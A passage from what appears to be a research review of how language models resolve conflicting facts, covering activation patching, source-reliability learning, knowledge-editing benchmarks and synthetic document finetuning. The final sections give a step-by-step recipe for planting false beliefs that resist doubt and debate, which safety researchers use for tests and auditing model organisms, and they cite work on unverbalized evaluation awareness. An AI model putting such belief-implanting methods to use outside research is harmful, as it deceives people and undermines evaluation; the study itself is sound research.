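The lens also shows how uncertain the prediction is at each layer, measured by its entropy. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell at the same pace in the conflicted model and its clean twin until layer 40. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the clean model but rose in the conflicted model towards 1 bit, the entropy of an even choice between two answers. The conflicted and clean versions of the other three models also diverged late.

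The competition between the two facts becomes visible in the model's prediction in the last few layers, but this doesn't establish that the conflict is located there. The lens can only detect information that already takes the form of a next word, and it is less reliable in early layers. The model may store the two facts elsewhere and might retrieve both universities much earlier, in a form the lens can't detect.

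### Changing the answer from inside

To find out which parts of the network affect the outcome, the researchers used activation patching. It copies part of the model's processing of one prompt into its processing of another:

1. Give the model a prompt about a different person, whose only biography names the University of Ukopnwm, and save the activations.
2. Give it the prompt about Cavalli, which it would normally complete with "Ohfgrgr".
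3. At the last token before the answer, replace the activation of one component with the saved one, and let the later layers run as usual.
4. Measure the change in each university's probability, $\Delta_t = P'_t - P_t$, and check whether the answer has flipped to "Ukopnwm".

In a variant, the saved activation comes from the clean twin as it processes the same prompt about Cavalli. This avoids introducing differences between two people. It also works for real subjects, where a matching person without a conflict is hard to find. Pham and colleagues used it on DynamicQA, a dataset of facts about real people, places and events, after adding contexts that contradicted some of the facts.

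Another method works on attention heads, the units within a layer that bring in information from earlier in the text. It runs the model twice on the same prompt. The first run saves the output of the 30 heads that most support the losing answer, and the second run inserts that output at five times its strength. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method flipped the answer.

| Model | Patching one layer, invented people | Patching one layer, real subjects | Amplifying 30 heads, invented people | Amplifying 30 heads, real subjects |
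|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

Changing one layer has modest success, and amplifying well-chosen heads from several layers nearly always works for invented people. Both methods do worse on real subjects in every model. Pham and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, where the real names and answers had already appeared in uncontrolled ways. For real subjects, they also found fewer heads that supported only one of the two answers, averaging 5 to 11 per case compared with 7 to 14 for invented people.

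The study also looked for a general mechanism that resolves conflicts. If one existed, the same heads should matter in conflicts about most people. The researchers collected the heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases, which gave 5 to 27 heads depending on the model. Patching these heads flipped 5% to 52% of the conflicts about invented people and 3% to 29% of those about real subjects. The researchers suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and that the stronger signal determines the answer, though they acknowledge that a finer search could still find a shared mechanism.

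Separate circuits would be a physical basis for Lewis's fragments, but patching is only weak evidence for them. An activation saved from someone who attended Ukopnwm may already contain the answer "Ukopnwm", so inserting it could flip the output regardless of how the model stores its facts about Cavalli. Heads that favour one university are also ambiguous evidence. The 2,000 people share just 25 universities, so such a head might promote the name "Ukopnwm" for anyone, without storing any fact about Cavalli.

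Amplification is better evidence because it strengthens only what the model itself computed from the original prompt. Its success suggests that the answer the model didn't give was still active while it gave the other one. A useful control would be to try amplifying a university that neither biography mentions. If that also worked nearly every time, the method would show only that strong enough amplification can make the model name any university.

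### Sources with a track record

When documents disagree, people often trust the source that has been right before. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to do something similar from ordinary fine-tuning. The work first appeared in 2023, and later studies cite it as the origin of the idea.

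The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage contained questions and answers about the disguised people, such as "What did xyz do? Queen", and definitions that matched each string to a person. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag agreed with the answers, so "xyz" really was Cleopatra. Definitions with the second tag contradicted the answers. For example, "abc" might be defined as Socrates when the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.

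The second stage contained only definitions of new strings, with no questions to confirm or contradict them. When the researchers then asked about the new people, the model answered better for those whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. Since nothing in the second stage rewarded favouring that tag, the first stage must have changed how the model learned.

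The training losses show that the model learned to reproduce both kinds of definition equally well. However, it made less use of the unreliable definitions when answering questions, which is a mild form of repetition without integration.

A tag could also outweigh the evidence from answers in the training data. In one variation, the reliable tag marked true definitions for most people and false ones for a few, and the other tag did the reverse. When the tags predicted accuracy 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the answers contradicted the false ones. When the tags did not predict accuracy, how much the model absorbed a definition depended only on whether it agreed with the answers.

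How this happens is unclear. The model may store which tag a definition had and use it when answering questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recover the tag from the model's activations during a question, but the classifiers failed for the standard word order, which counts against this explanation. Another possibility involves the gradients, the directions in which each training example pushes the weights. Gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with those for the matching questions, so learning the definition also improved the answers. Neither explanation easily accounts for the finding that, when asked directly for a disguised person's name, the model did better with definitions that had an entirely new tag than with those that had the reliable one. The researchers say they are unsure how to explain this.

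*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) later interprets the effect as inference to the best explanation. The answers in the training data would make sense if one source were reliable, and the model behaves as if it had drawn that conclusion.

Unlike the second stage, *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) set two sources against each other over the same person. It trained a model with 7 billion parameters on biographies of 1,000 invented people, in which newspapers from group A and group B contradicted each other in every detail. For some of the people, the training data also included neutral biographies, most of which agreed with group A and a few with group B. For the rest, it included only one biography from each group. The model came to prefer group A's version for those people too, and the preference was stronger when group A had a larger majority among the neutral biographies.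 The same happened when the only difference between the sources was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

The model also had preferences from pretraining. With five biographies in each style, it gave the newspaper-style version more probability than the novel-style one for 63.9% of test statements. It favoured correct over poor spelling in 59.5% of cases. Each fact had only one rival, so splitting can't explain these figures, but they don't show how large the preferences were. The preference for newspapers disappeared after fine-tuning on data in which novels and newspapers agreed equally often with other biographies, and it reversed when novels agreed nine times as often.

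Li and colleagues also tested the model on statements written in the style of a novel. If the model had learned to use each version in its own style, it should have favoured the novel version more often on these statements. It still favoured the newspaper version in 64.8% of cases. Even with a clear stylistic cue, the model leaned towards the same version in both styles.

Slocum and colleagues found less sensitivity to sources. Varying how credible their synthetic documents looked had little effect on how well models learned a claim, although replacing technical language with lay language weakened learning somewhat. Part of the reason may be that their documents all supported the same claim, whereas the biography experiments included two conflicting versions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also found that models learned formal text faster when there was no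 conflict. Quantity may matter too, since after tens of thousands of documents a model may have learned the claim so thoroughly that the source no longer makes a visible difference.

Agreement among the documents did make a difference for Slocum and colleagues. They started with deliberately poor documents, which contained vague statements, unfilled placeholders and details that contradicted the planted account. Making these documents more consistent and direct improved them considerably, and by more than making them realistic did.

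### Whether the later claim wins

A model could also use training order to settle a conflict. If it could tell that it learned 350°F before 450°F, it could treat the second as an update. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found in *Fresh in Memory* that models do carry information about training order. They divided 16,000 famous people, with their identities disguised, into six groups and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each group in turn. When they averaged the model's activations for questions about each group, the six averages lay in training order along one direction in activation space.

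A linear classifier could distinguish individual people in the first group from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people it had not seen. Groups closer together in time were harder to separate. After some extra training, a model that had learned two groups in sequence could output which group a person belonged to with about 80% accuracy. The signal persisted through 30 further passes through all six groups shuffled together, although the classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%.

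Training on an old group again moved that group to the recent end of the direction, and training longer on one group moved it further the same way, so the direction doesn't simply record when the model was trained on each group. Some kind of familiarity may be involved, though the signal remained after the researchers matched the groups on several measures of confidence.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues show that a model has the information it would need to favour the newer of two claims, but they don't claim that models use this signal in ordinary answers. The study also doesn't test conflicting facts, because each person belonged to a single group and the model never learned one thing about someone and later the opposite. They list contradictory statements in different stages as future work.

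A newer claim could win simply because later training damages earlier learning, whether or not the two conflict. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned a fact and then ten further facts. The model could still use the first fact in only 8 to 9% of cases when each later fact was taught as one repeated statement, compared with 44 to 48% when the later facts were taught through varied examples. Even after a model stopped answering questions about a fact, the original statement often remained more probable than it had been before training. An experiment on conflicting updates therefore needs a control in which the later facts are unrelated. Without one, researchers could mistake ordinary forgetting for a preference for newer information, and the old statement's raised probability for a belief the model still holds.

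### From invented people to large models

All these models are small by current standards, and several of the effects change with size. On the main mathematics dataset, the preference for correct answers over random errors appeared only at 86 million parameters. The effect of source tags became noticeable at one billion, and Li and colleagues found that the preference for newspaper style grew with size in the one model family they tested for this. Experiments on small models therefore probably understate how readily a large one will favour the better supported side of a conflict. Size isn't the only factor, since two models of about 415 million parameters with different designs assigned 51.2% and 56.8% of the probability to correct answers in Krestnikov's tests on new problems.

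The tie between correct solutions and a consistent false rule hardly changed from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters, which suggests that scale alone does not break it. But those models were trained only on text in which the two were equally common. A large pretrained model fine-tuned on the false rule $a(b + c) = ab + c$ has already seen far more correct algebra than examples of that rule, so the experiment doesn't predict what it will do.

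Invented people have the same advantage and drawback. Pretraining contains nothing about Cavalli, so the experimenter knows exactly how often each claim occurred, but nothing else the model has learned makes one university more plausible than the other. A false baking temperature, by contrast, conflicts with what the model has learned about recipes, ovens and burnt cakes. The drop in success on real subjects suggests that these connections to other learned facts matter, although fine-tuning introduced those conflicts too.

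The experiments also reveal little about what models infer from their training data. Pham and colleagues and Li and colleagues asked for details that the biographies stated outright, and only the questions about disguised people required a model to combine a definition with something it already knew. The evidence for mixtures is therefore much better than the evidence for or against fragments, which should switch several details together. The existing biographies could be used to test for fragments. Cavalli studied finance at Ohfgrgr in one version and economics at Ukopnwm in the other. A researcher could find a phrasing that makes the model answer "Ohfgrgr" and use the same phrasing in a separate prompt to ask what he studied. If the model usually answers finance, it has kept the two biographies apart, and if it answers economics half the time, it has blended them.

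## Knowledge edits that do not reach their consequences

A knowledge edit is meant to change one stored fact by adjusting a small part of a model's weights. The training text is often a single short statement, such as "the sibling of Prince is Nicholas Carminowe". The text doesn't include what else would have to be true if the statement were, so the edit can change the model's other answers only through weights they share with the edited fact.

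### What an edit changes in the weights

Editing methods describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, here Prince, *sibling* and Carminowe. Many of them treat one of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, as a lookup table. The activations at the end of the subject's name act as a key $k$, and the layer's weight matrix $W$ converts the key into a value $Wk$, which later layers use to produce an answer. The method finds a value $v^*$ that leads to the new answer, then changes the matrix so that the same key produces it. The simplest change that does this is

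$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

For any other key $k'$, the layer's output then shifts by

$$(v^* - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top k'}{k^\top k}$$

How much an edit affects another fact depends on how much the two facts' keys overlap. An edit therefore changes unrelated facts that have similar keys, but leaves the facts it should change by implication as they were if their keys are very different.

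ROME, a widely used method, applies a refined version of this formula to one layer, and MEMIT extends it to many facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts the update to directions that leave the layer's output unchanged for a chosen set of other keys. MEND instead trains a second network to turn the gradient for the new fact into a more local update.

### Six tests for one new sibling

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that the usual tests of knowledge editing were too narrow. Those tests checked whether the model repeated the new fact, including in paraphrase, and whether unrelated facts survived, but not whether related facts changed as they should. If the footballer Lionel Messi changes teams, for example, the league he plays in may change too. Cohen and colleagues call these further changes ripple effects. Their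 benchmark, RippleEdits, has six tests, shown here for an edit that gives Prince a new sibling.

| Test | Question after the edit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince, because the relation runs both ways |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession becomes a correct answer |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
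| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The researchers tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with up to 20 billion parameters. They counted only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model already knew, so ignorance of those facts can't explain the failures. Average accuracy across the six tests still ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model, the method and the set of facts.

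The averages combine very different scores. Scores for subject aliasing never fell below 86.8%, while ROME on GPT-2 XL scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on both kinds of compositionality. Popular subjects were harder to reason about. On the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

The lookup-table picture partly explains this pattern. "Prince Roger Nelson" probably produces a key much like the one for "Prince". A question about Carminowe's sibling produces a key for Carminowe, which the edit never touched. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince, so the model has to identify the founder before the edit can take effect. A question about Prince's mother contains his name, so the edit can change the answer even though it should stay the same.

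Cohen and colleagues also tested a baseline that left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". It scored 29 points higher than ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and more than 10 points higher on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The models could therefore draw many of the required inferences when the fact was in the prompt, but often failed to when it was only in the weights.

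### No spread, wrong spread and collateral damage

A low score on these tests can reflect three different failures. The model may state the new fact but keep its old answers about everything that follows from it (no spread). It may change related answers to ones that don't follow from the new fact (wrong spread). Or the edit may corrupt facts it should have left unchanged (collateral damage). Only in the first case has the model registered the premise without integrating it. A model that gives a new but wrong answer about Prince's family has lost its old account without gaining a consistent new one.

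Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave their original answer in 20.5% to 27% of these failures, declined to answer in 31% to 45%, with phrases such as "a mystery", and produced a wrong name or irrelevant text in the rest. Repeating the original answer was therefore the least common kind of failure. These figures may understate how often an edit fails to reach its consequences, because two of the six tests check that an old answer survives, and a model can't fail those by giving the old answer.

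### Facts that move together

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) offer an account of which facts an edit will move. Let $g_x$ be the gradient of the probability that the model gives to the answer for fact $x$. A small step of size $\eta$ in that direction changes the probability of the answer for another fact $y$ by approximately

$$\Delta P(y) \approx \eta\; g_x \cdot g_y$$

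If the two gradients point the same way, training on one fact also raises the other, and if they are at right angles, it has almost no effect. Qin and colleagues measure the angle with the cosine:

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos(g_x, g_y)$$

The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model and compared this similarity with how well each edit carried over to related facts. The correlation was as high as 0.85. The data points formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters. There was no significant correlation on the preservation and relation specificity tests.

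The account is most informative where it conflicts with logic. Qin and colleagues changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria and looked at three kinds of question:

- **Negation.** The models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The probabilities for the original and the negated sentence rose almost in proportion.
- **Over-ripple.** Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The gradient for "Syria" was much closer to that of the edit.
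- **Language.** After an edit in one language, the Chinese–English model Baichuan did badly on the same fact in the other. Most of the similarities were close to zero.

The paper's abstract attributes all three failures to low similarity, but the measured similarity for negation was very high. The theory should predict this, since the negated sentence shares almost all its words with the original and so shifts with it when the original is edited. In the terms used above, negation and over-ripple are cases of wrong spread, and the language failure is a case of no spread.

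Gradient similarity is worse at predicting effects on facts from other subjects. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) measured how far editing one fact shifted a model's answer about another, using 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models. Gradient similarity had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.69 with the size of the shift. A simpler measure, the cosine similarity between the two facts' activations at one middle layer, reached 0.70 to 0.92. The researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of shifts, which tends to raise both sets of correlations. Both studies are correlational, and Baser and colleagues predict only the size of the shift, not whether the new answer will be correct.

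### Edited models against an ideal reasoner

Many consequences are only probable. Someone who learns that a person went to a different university should revise their guess about that person's job to some degree. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, built an artificial world in which the correct size of such a revision can be calculated exactly. They generated 204 million tokens of simple statements from Wikidata, with dependencies such as education affecting occupation, and trained an 83-million-parameter model on them. They then calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the same text.

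The reasoner works by counting. If $n_o$ is the number of statements that give object $o$ for a subject $s$ and relation $r$, its probability is

$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}$$

For a property such as occupation, it averages over the places where the person may have studied:

$$p(\text{job} \mid s) = \sum_{u} p(\text{job} \mid u)\; p(u \mid s)$$

Here $u$ runs over the universities. An edit counts as a large batch of new observations. In one version, these are enough to make the reasoner at least 95% sure of the edited fact. If 70% of a university's graduates are politicians, a reasoner who is 95% sure that someone studied there gives a probability of at least $0.95 \times 0.7$, or about 67%, that the person is a politician.

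One edit moved the writer Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University. In this world, that should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model learned the new university but did not update the occupation. It didn't even come to accept the edited statement with "is true" added to it.

For edits that should have changed a dependent answer, the model gave the edited fact correctly every time but the dependent fact correctly only 1% of the time. Its probabilities for the dependent facts were off by 0.59 on average, up from 0.34 before the edit. The edits hardly affected its predictions about other people.

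This standard is harsh, though. In this world a person's occupation depends only on education, so the ideal reasoner ignores every sentence that states Coates's occupation directly. A real reader who had often seen her described as a producer would have good reason to keep believing she was one. The model may also have memorised each person's occupation without learning how occupation depends on education, in which case it fails partly because it doesn't know the rule. Hase and colleagues used only one editing method, a rank-1 adapter, and accept that a larger model might do better.

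Hase and colleagues also list 12 problems with editing a belief, several of which concern what should follow from an edit. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American or both Canadian, and the edit does not determine which. An edit also has no source or context that could explain it. And if a model is not a single believer, it is unclear whose belief the edit has changed. They add that neither pretraining nor human feedback rewards a model for revising its beliefs well, so the model may have no such ability for a few training steps on one sentence to draw on. The one exception they mention is the finding that models sometimes learn more from sources with a good track record.

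### Damage to unrelated facts

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a language model on contradictions has much worse side effects than training it on new facts. The researchers worked mainly with the smallest GPT-2 model and ran some tests on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They trained the model on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 others, and finally on statements that contradicted some or all of those 1,000. They then tested it on the original 2,000, which the contradictions did not mention. The table gives the results for the smallest model.

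| Contradictions | Full fine-tuning: unrelated facts kept / contradictions learned | ROME: kept / learned | MEMIT: kept / learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% / 100% | 89.1% / 24.0% | 96.2% / 0% |
| 100 | 23.8% / 99.8% | 43.1% / 30.0% | 97.6% / 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% / 99.1% | 15.2% / 16.0% | 60.5% / 19.8% |

When the researchers instead added 1,000 facts that contradicted nothing, ordinary fine-tuning kept about 93% of the old facts. Restricting those updates to rarely used neurons kept more than 98%, but the same restriction did not protect old facts when 1,000 contradictions were added. MEMIT's high scores in the first two rows mean little, because it learned almost none of the contradictions.

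Clemente and colleagues conclude that contradiction itself is destructive. But in the table, 10 contradictions did more harm than 1,000 under full fine-tuning, so heavy training on a handful of sentences may be a large part of the problem. Full fine-tuning also needed twice as many passes to learn contradictions as to learn new facts, which probably moved the weights further. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* warns of a similar confound, because forgetting increases with how far an update moves the model. The extra training can't be the whole explanation, however, because low-rank adapters trained with identical settings for both kinds of fact showed the same contrast.

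The researchers had fine-tuned the 2,000 "unrelated" facts into the model shortly beforehand, as short statements from the same dataset as the contradictions. Facts that appear in many forms in the pretraining data may be more robust. There seems to be no direct replication, and the models are small and old.

A drop in recall also does not prove that the knowledge is gone. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on new synthetic biographies. Their recall of old facts collapsed, recovered as training continued on the same new facts, and then declined more slowly. The old facts never reappeared in the data, so the knowledge must have survived the collapse. Clemente and colleagues did not test for this kind of recovery.

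A model trained on false statements can also fail to reproduce the statements themselves. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports an experiment that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on false statements such as "the capital of Germany is Paris". For facts the model did not know before this training, it then gave the false answer in 55.6% of cases, the correct answer in 7.1%, and neither in 37.2%.

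Clemente and colleagues found that conflicts can be detected in advance. Simple classifiers using a pretrained model's activations and gradients sorted statements into familiar, new and contradictory with about 95% accuracy. The new statements were about invented people and places, which probably made them easier to recognise. Even so, the model contains a signal that a statement conflicts with what it has learned, which ordinary training does not explicitly use.

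### When the conflicting premise is in the prompt

In Cohen and colleagues' tests, putting a fact in the prompt worked better than editing the model, but prompting also has limits. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) use the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer it, a model must set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France while still using the stored fact that the tower is in Paris.

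OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing gives 50%. When the premise agreed with the models' existing knowledge, accuracy was between 90% and 100%. When it added something new, such as rain causing a boy called Timmy to eat vegetables, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted their knowledge, accuracy fell to about 50%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised accuracy on new information to about 90% but helped only marginally with contradictions.

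Some of these questions have debatable answers. For example, one premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. A model might answer no because it fails to use the premise, or because a larger desert doesn't necessarily make cacti grow. Near-chance accuracy on such questions is therefore weaker evidence of a reasoning failure than it would be on the Eiffel Tower question.

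A second experiment avoids this ambiguity. Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts until they could combine two facts they had never seen combined. They then fine-tuned the models on questions with counterfactual premises, some of which were irrelevant to the answer. The models first learned to repeat whatever name the premise contained, much as the edited models answered "Syria" to everything about DiCaprio. They never learned to ignore irrelevant premises, even though these made up a third of the fine-tuning data. The models reached 100% on a control task that changed only the format of the answer, so fine-tuning itself was not the obstacle.

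When the researchers mixed the counterfactual questions into pretraining instead, accuracy approached 100% on every type. The models could therefore learn when to override a stored fact, but not from fine-tuning after they had learned the facts.

### Editing methods that aim at the consequences

Later methods try to make edits spread to their consequences, but some of the apparent progress depends on how researchers measure it. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) separates out the 31.9% of RippleEdits questions in its test set whose answers appear word for word in the edit, because a model can answer these by copying. Ordinary fine-tuning of a one-billion-parameter model on the new statement raised accuracy on questions about consequences from 11.6% to 76.0% when the answer was in the edit, but lowered it from 9.2% to 7.8% when the answer was not.

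Liu and colleagues' method modifies MEND by training the second network on examples of edits together with questions about their consequences, so that it learns to produce updates that also change the model's answers to such questions. This raised accuracy on the harder questions to 22.4%, compared with 12.7% for the best earlier editing method. Putting the fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%. Many of the remaining failures may be due to missing knowledge, because the benchmark includes obscure people and Liu and colleagues did not filter out facts that the model lacked.

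A second test therefore uses well-known countries and other familiar entities. In one example, the model is told through an edit that the fictional Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, then asked for the currency of his birth country. The method scored 64.0% on the kinds of entity and relation seen in training and 17.7% when both were new. It seems to learn particular kinds of inference more than a general ability to integrate a fact.

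The highest recent scores come from giving the editing method the consequences of an edit along with the edit itself. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate a set of related facts for each edit, some of which should change and some of which should not. Their method plans all the changes together, discouraging incompatible targets for facts with similar keys and limiting changes that would disturb the facts to preserve. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, it scored 72.1% on logical generalisation, compared with 60.5% for AlphaEdit, and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 55.7%. Its edits therefore reached more of their consequences and did less damage to other facts.

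AlphaEdit also received the generated facts, so neither method had to infer the consequences. In *SUIT* (2025), which tested 100 single edits, AlphaEdit scored 21% on logical generalisation and zero on the second kind of compositionality. The two evaluations differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that much of the improvement comes from stating the consequences. Synthetic documents state far more of them, and Slocum and colleagues found that training on such documents implants claims more deeply than AlphaEdit does.

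## Synthetic documents that contradict what a model knows

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of generated documents that take a claim for granted. Safety researchers use it to mislead a model about its situation during a test, or to build models with known flaws for testing auditing methods.

### How researchers make the documents

Slocum and colleagues follow these steps for each claim:

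1. Write the account of a world in which the claim is true, which they call a "universe context". One of their claims is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. Its account names a discoverer, cites a study of 14 million trades and reports that a hedge fund improved its predictions by 23%, all of it invented.
2. Have a language model list types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
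3. Have it propose specific documents of each type and write them out.
4. Have it criticise and revise each document once. A second round of revision did not help.
5. Tag each of the 40,000 documents and mix in 40,000 untagged web pages. The loss skips the tag, so the model doesn't learn to write it.
6. Train a low-rank adapter of rank 64 on the mixture in a single pass.

The documents average about 500 tokens, so the model trains on about 20 million tokens about one claim. Generating them costs about $80. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how one short account can produce so much varied text. It drew 11 key facts from its account, generated 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, for a total of 33,000 ideas, and then wrote between one and ten documents per idea.

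### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues chose claims that differ in how badly they conflict with what a model has already learned.

| Class | Number | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Honeybees defending their colony can fly faster than 80 mph | Basic science, history or geography |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
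| Event before the end of the training data | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | The record of one event |
| Event after the end of the training data | 5 | The Assad regime crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing the model has read |

They implanted each claim separately in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods: prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF. For prompting, a Claude model from Anthropic wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the account into single-sentence facts, each with a subject and an object. Another Claude model judged whether each answer fitted the planted version or the original, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers.

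AlphaEdit did badly on nearly every test. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the method was designed for short associations such as a country and its capital. A sentence like "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and adding the missing context blurs the activations that AlphaEdit relies on. Using more rewordings of each fact didn't consistently improve its results. The table therefore compares only the other two methods.

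| Test | Prompting | SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Uses the claim, unless egregious | Uses the claim, unless egregious |
| Indirect consequences and rough estimates | Uses the claim | Uses the claim |
| Instruction to doubt its training | Belief falls sharply | Belief falls slightly |
| Critique of a text containing the claim | Finds the falsehood much more often | Usually misses it, unless egregious |
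| Four-turn debate | Often abandons the claim | Usually keeps it, less reliably if egregious |

### Whether the models use the claim

The practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, came with tools and realistic requirements, and good results on them are evidence that the model has integrated the claim. The questions about consequences, such as one about safety rules for hot equipment in a commercial bakery, never mention the claim. The Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations, include one of the bakery's equipment budget. The model trained on the false law of gravity also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

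The published transcripts are a reason for some caution about the estimates. The researchers asked each model to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The SDF model cited the invented Fibonacci research as a source of demand and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the research but estimated $23 million. The AlphaEdit model didn't mention it and estimated $23.4 million. The judge looks for specific details of the planted account, not for a difference in the final number, so a high score shows that the claim came up in the model's reasoning, but not that it changed the result.

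The judge's instructions also differ between tests on how to score answers that mention neither version. Such answers generally count as evidence for the original belief in the consequences test, but count as ambiguous and are excluded in the Fermi estimates. Suppose a model uses the planted claim in 30 of 100 answers, the original fact in 5, and neither in 65. It would score 30% under the first rule and 86% under the second. A model could therefore appear to have integrated the planted claim in the Fermi test even though most of its answers don't use it. The results for practical tasks and consequences are better evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to repeat the claim, though the practical tasks also exclude vague answers.

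### Whether the claim survives a challenge

A prompted model uses a claim about as widely as a model trained with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), so use alone can't show whether either has given up its old belief. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Prompted models often reverted to the true answer, while most SDF models did not.

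In Kansas, for example, 59% of voters rejected an amendment called "Value Them Both", but in the training documents an amendment called "Value the Unborn" passed by 52% to 48%. When told to doubt its training, the SDF model replied that the amendment had passed "according to verified information". The prompted model correctly answered that it had failed.

In the critique test, the researchers showed the SDF model an answer containing the planted story, said that another model with false beliefs had written it, and asked what was false. The model looked for the error in a minor detail, whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked in court, rather than in the planted claim. It found nothing definite and concluded again that the amendment had passed.

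In the debates, a second model tried over four turns to expose contradictions in each model's claims. SDF models usually kept their claims and often tried to persuade their opponent. But the opponent's arguments in the Kansas debate were weak. It objected that a four-point margin was too narrow to have such immediate legal effects, which isn't a contradiction, since a proposal can become law by a narrow majority. The prompted model gave way to similar arguments and called its own account "problematic", yet it never stated that the amendment had failed. The debates therefore partly measure how easily a model yields to pressure, whatever it believes. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) likewise found that ordinary SDF withstood pressure better than their variant, which supplies the claim in the prompt.

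Other challenges used real facts that are incompatible with the claim. The SDF models often answered that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and kept both the fact and the claim. This is a simple way to maintain a contradiction, because the model never checks whether both can be true.

A simulated web search had much more effect. When it returned a detailed account of the true version, belief in the planted claim fell substantially. But a search result containing the false version had a comparable effect on the original model, which had never been trained on the claim. Models rely heavily on documents they have just read, so the fall doesn't show that the planted belief was especially weak.

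The researchers also compared SDF with acting by putting models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. A model told to pretend often dropped the subtle claims and the false past events, while the SDF models kept them far more often.

### Whether more thinking helps

A model with more time to reason might notice that a planted claim conflicts with its other knowledge. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, using six claims divided equally among egregious, subtle and past events. They varied the amount of reasoning in four ways:

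- asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps;
- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis;
- telling the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day;
- forcing it to use an exact number of tokens.

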